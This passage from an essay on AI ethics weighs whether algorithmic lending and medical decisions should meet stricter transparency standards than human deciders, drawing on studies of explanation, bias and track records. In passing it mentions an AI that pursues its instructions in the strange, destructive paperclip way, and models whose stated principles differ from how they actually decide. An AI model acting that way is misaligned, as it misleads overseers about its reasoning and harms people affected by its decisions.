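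They also give two more general reasons. Engineers can inspect and change an algorithm far more easily than anyone can rewire a brain, and this control makes people more responsible for what algorithms do. They add in a footnote that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive inspection. Neither reason depends on the claim that people are more transparent than machines, so evidence that people confabulate doesn't refute them.

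### Familiar and unfamiliar mistakes

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill argues that what remains hidden is more dangerous in machines than in people, though he doesn't dispute that machines can be as transparent. Human thinking evolved slowly and its hidden processes are much the same in everyone, whereas AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals. His most extreme example is an AI that follows its instructions in some strange way and turns the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would choose. He also worries that AI will invent new forms of racism and new ways to hide them, while people will go on being racist in predictable ways.

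For lending, the concern about discrimination is more relevant. A bank knows that officers may hold an accent against an applicant, and it can train them or have a second officer read the file. It is harder to guard against a pattern nobody has thought of, like the blue edges one network used to recognise aeroplanes. Hill probably overstates how uniform people are, given how much two underwriters can disagree about the same case, but that disagreement has one advantage for applicants.

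Suppose 1,000 officers each decide 1,000 applications a year and wrongly refuse one in 200. Together they make 5,000 wrong refusals. A network with the same error rate would make as many if it decided all million applications. But many of the officers' mistakes depend on who read the file, so a wrongly refused applicant has a good chance with another officer. If every branch uses the same network, she will get the same refusal everywhere. Zerilli and colleagues' comparison with supreme courts doesn't fully answer this problem, because a supreme court publishes its reasons and lawyers can criticise them.

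### A stated reason as a commitment

The case for one standard also assumes that giving a reason only describes a past decision. Peters denies that people and machines are equally opaque, because people tend to live up to the reasons they give. Philosophers call this mindshaping.

He imagines a network that predicts reoffending from ethnicity. A separate program, built to explain the network, attributes the predictions to age, because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The explanation will stay false until a programmer corrects it. If a judge gave the same false explanation of her own decisions, colleagues and lawyers would expect her to follow it and would criticise her when she didn't. She might then start to give age real weight, which would make her explanation more accurate over time.

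Some evidence suggests that stated reasons can have lasting effects. In a 2018 experiment, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate political statements, then gave some of them false feedback about their answers. Many didn't notice and defended a view they hadn't expressed. Their attitudes changed, and the change was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons. In the Singapore study of faces, by contrast, the effect faded within days or weeks.

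Peters adds that an expert's intuition may have started as conscious reasoning. A doctor can recognise an illness at a glance after forgetting the rules she learned as a student. Her judgement is opaque now, but it grew out of rules that other people had examined. Peters accepts that prejudices can become habits in the same way.

The argument is more useful for predicting later decisions than for explaining one already made. If the officer refused an applicant because of her accent but cited her debts, his new commitment to judging by debts can't change why he refused her. He could also become stricter about debts and still dislike accents. His explanation would then be closer to the truth but would still leave out what the applicant most needs to know. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent. In 2022 he knew of no study that had compared how well human and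 machine explanations predict later decisions.

### Models trained on written principles

Peters assumes that one system makes the decision and another explains it, with no feedback from the explanation to the decision. That is true of a risk network with an explanation tool attached, but less true of a language model that reads the application, refuses it and explains why, because the same weights do all three. If the model then considers another application in the same conversation, it can read the reason it gave for the first, which may affect its next decision. In a new conversation, the reason is gone unless the bank has stored it.

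Training can make the link more lasting. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it using a written principle and rewrites it. Training then adjusts the weights to make answers like the rewritten one more likely. A bank could similarly collect the reasons its model gives, have the model check new decisions against them, and train it on the corrected decisions. The stated reasons would then help shape later decisions, which is the feedback that Peters thought machines lacked.

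So his claim doesn't hold for every possible machine, but it may hold for most of those in use. A model can also learn to recite a principle without learning to follow it, so fluent statements of the principle are poor evidence that the training worked. Similarly, one model learned to describe carrying the one when it actually added numbers in a different way.

The bank could test this by giving the model pairs of new applications that differ in a single fact, both before and after the extra training. Suppose that, according to the model's stated reasons, debts decide most cases and postcodes never matter. After the training, changing the debts should alter more of its decisions than before, and changing the postcode should alter fewer. For comparison, the bank could train a second copy in the same way but with the reasons shuffled among the applications. If both copies changed equally, the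 stated reasons would not have caused the change.

Even if the test succeeded, the model would not be answerable in the way an officer is. An officer corrects herself partly because she expects criticism, but the bank has to notice the model's inconsistency and pay for more training. Peters warns that people may trust a machine's reasons too much because they assume it will try to live up to them, as a person would. A polite letter from a chatbot encourages people to assume this.

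### The feeling of understanding a judge

Zerilli and colleagues suspected that people are stricter with machines because they overestimate how transparent other people are. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, tested this in three online experiments with about 400 people each. Half the participants read about a person, and half about an algorithm, judging whether a prisoner would reoffend, assessing a job applicant's video interview, or diagnosing arthritis from a scan.

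The participants rated how well they understood the decider's process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half gave the rating straight away. The others first had to explain the process in detail and write "GAP" wherever they didn't know something.

| Decider | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm for the same task | 3.96 | 3.03 |
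| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm for the same task | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm for the same task | 3.17 | 2.61 |

At first, people felt that they understood the judge much better than the algorithm, by 1.39 points. Among those who had tried to explain the process, the difference was only 0.19 points. It also shrank in the other two experiments, though it was still 0.8 points for the recruiter.

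Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens partly because people imagine how they would decide and assume another person does the same. In another experiment with 400 people, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at judging who will reoffend, and others that ordinary people are bad at it. Participants rated their understanding before and after trying to explain. In the group told people are good at it, the rating fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. In the other group, it fell by 0.48 for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm, a difference that could be due to chance.

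In an experiment with another 400 people, writing about how they differed from a radiologist reduced the later fall in their ratings from 1.06 to 0.36 points. Writing about how they differed from an algorithm had no clear effect.

These experiments measured how well people felt they understood the decider, not how much they knew about it. They also covered only people with no information about how the decider worked. Bonezzi and colleagues point out that the same habit could make people trust humans less, if someone inclined to favour applicants of her own background expects a recruiter to do the same.

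The results are good evidence that feeling that we understand a loan officer is a poor reason to be lenient with her. They don't settle whether machines should meet a stricter standard, because the arguments about design, shared mistakes and control don't depend on that feeling.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London questions whether explanation should come first. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. Careful trials can show that a treatment helps even if nobody can explain why.

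Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible when treating breast cancer, on the theory that this made it less likely to return, until trials proved the theory wrong. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who were given high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed the disease more often than the comparison group. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice".

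He interprets the pneumonia network differently from the researchers who rejected it. He thinks its prediction about asthma was correct but unsuited to deciding whom to send home. His remedy is to approve a system for a particular task, as regulators approve a drug for a particular illness, and to test it on that task against the alternatives. He also wants developers to test it on several sets of data and to keep checking its accuracy once it is in use.

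Other writers defend explanations in medicine. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to the charge of lethal prejudice. One reason to agree with it is that an accurate prediction helps a patient only if the doctor knows what to do with it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and AI systems more accurate. London's position still allows explanations where trials show that they help.

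In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) takes a view close to London's where science is concerned. He suggests that requiring full transparency before trusting an AI system's results may be too demanding, because conclusions drawn from evidence are uncertain even when people do all the work. This doesn't contradict his earlier argument, since one can trust a result without believing the system is as transparent as a person.

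The comparison with medicine only partly fits lending. A drug trial assigns patients to treatments at random, whereas a bank normally sees repayment only from people it accepted. Doctor and patient also want the same outcome, but a bank can profit from a policy that is bad for many of the people it refuses. Evidence that the policy works for the bank therefore doesn't justify it to them.

### Is discrimination easier to find in an algorithm?

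Fairness can also be a reason to use algorithms. In a 2018 article, Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. An officer who turns down foreign-born applicants may hide her reason or not know it herself. An investigator can examine an algorithm's training data and the outcome it was trained to predict, then change an applicant's place of birth and see whether the output changes.

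Researchers who study people have to go to much more trouble. In an experiment published in 2004, Mullainathan and Marianne Bertrand sent employers nearly 5,000 invented CVs. Those with names common among white Americans got about 50 per cent more replies than similar ones with names common among Black Americans. This was strong evidence of discrimination across many employers, but it couldn't show why any one of them had ignored a particular CV.

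Changing the place of birth doesn't catch all discrimination, because a network may use the postcode as a substitute. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure unjustified differences in how a person or machine treats similarly qualified members of different groups, whether or not the decider intended those differences or considered group membership.

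An invented case shows why the choice of comparison matters. A bank receives loan applications from 100 people in each of two groups, all with a 5 per cent risk of default. It refuses everyone who lives in Dock and accepts everyone who lives in Hill. Dock is home to 80 of the applicants from the first group and 20 from the second, so the bank refuses four times as many people from the first group.

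| | First group refused | Second group refused |
|---|---|---|
| In Dock | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 |
| In Hill | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| All with a 5 per cent risk | 80 per cent | 20 per cent |

Comparing only people in the same postcode shows no difference between the groups, but comparing people with the same risk shows a gap of 60 percentage points, which the bank's interest in repayment can't justify. An investigator can make the comparison by risk for an officer's past decisions as well as for a network's, but either way she needs good risk estimates, which are hardest to get for people the bank has never lent to.

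Kleinberg and colleagues' argument also depends on access, and they called for rules that make companies keep the necessary records and let others examine them. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) concerns companies that deliberately keep their algorithms opaque, citing trade secrets or the risk that applicants will game the system. The same researchers had argued earlier that applicants have little power to game even a fully transparent system. If a bank refuses all outside testing, its network may be harder to investigate than its loan officer, because testers can at least send the officer applications without revealing that they are tests. Hill could then be right that networks hide new forms of discrimination, even though Kleinberg and colleagues are right that testing could reveal them.

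### When a tested track record is enough

A bank makes many decisions that nobody needs explained individually. It may use a network to estimate how many of its 50,000 loans will default next year, so that it can set money aside. If the estimates have been accurate for several years, and better than those of simpler methods, it hardly matters why the network rated one borrower slightly above another. The same goes for a network that reads scanned payslips, provided staff and applicants can correct its mistakes.

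Following London, the bank should test the network on the task it will perform and repeat the test when conditions change. A network that does well on car loans may do badly on mortgages. For lending decisions, the bank also needs to know whether the people it turned away would have repaid. It could estimate this, at some cost, by lending to a small random sample of them. If it lends to 100 and 70 repay, the share of all rejected applicants who would repay is probably between about 60 and 80 per cent.

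The argument from track records applies to people as much as to machines. If a bank has recorded an officer's unexplained hunches and found that they predict default, that record can justify using the hunches to decide which files get a second look.

### When the applicant is owed a reason

A refusal is different, because even a perfect track record doesn't show that this applicant would have defaulted. Suppose the bank refuses everyone whose estimated risk of default is above 20 per cent, and the 1,000 people it refuses have an average risk of 30 per cent. If the estimates are right, 700 of those people would have repaid. The policy may still be sensible for the bank, but each of the 700 has good reason to ask what counted against her and whether it should have.

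She also needs to know what she can do next. Bram Vaassen argues that opaque algorithms can undermine people's autonomy by hiding how people could affect the outcome. He thinks we can plausibly provide the necessary transparency without opening the black box. That fits the finding that rerunning a model with altered facts often answers her question better than a heat map or a list of shares.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) goes further and treats opacity as a defect in a decision's legitimacy, because people can't recognise an authority as rightful without reasons they can understand, or credible substitutes for them. This is a strong claim about a private lender, since applicants can go elsewhere if other lenders use different systems. It is more convincing when most lenders rely on the same score. Müller's *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) describes a more modest demand for "justification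 to an extent" rather than full transparency.

For the loan, that demand means something different for each decider:

- If a network refused the applicant, the bank should give her a reason that it has tested on the copy it used, and a change that would reverse the result. Somebody with the power to correct the decision should look at any fact she disputes.
- If an officer refused her, he should write down his reasons before he learns what anyone else thinks. A second officer should then read the file without seeing them. The bank should also compare the weights he reports with those in his past decisions.
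- If a committee refused her, the minutes should record what each member thought about each condition, so that the bank can tell her whose doubts she would have had to answer.

In every case the bank should treat the reason in its letter as a commitment. If the letter cites only the applicant's debts, and she pays them off while nothing else changes, the bank should lend to her or explain what its first letter left out. The bank would then have to change the network when its decisions departed from the reasons given, so a network's explanation would have some of the influence on later decisions that Peters finds human reasons have.

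### When to keep an opaque decider out

The bank shouldn't use an opaque network to refuse loans if a readable model would predict default about as well, as Rudin expects for data of this kind. It also shouldn't use a network that only the supplier can test, because the bank couldn't check the reasons it gives applicants. It shouldn't refuse a loan on an officer's hunch alone if nobody has compared her past hunches with whether borrowers repaid.

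A harder case is a network that officially only advises. In a 2025 review of the debate in medicine, Blackman is persuaded by the arguments against black boxes that act autonomously, but not by those against all tools that lack an explanation. This seems right, as long as the person receiving the advice is really free to reject it.

Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes a system where that freedom was in doubt. An American insurance group used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The company called it a "care-support tool", but the news organisation STAT found that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the program's predictions, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. Patients lost cover for care their own doctors considered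 necessary.

A bank could create the same problem by giving lower ratings to officers who disagree with its network. To check whether this is happening, it should record how often officers overrule the network, what happens to them when they do, and whether the applicants they accepted against the network's recommendation repay their loans.
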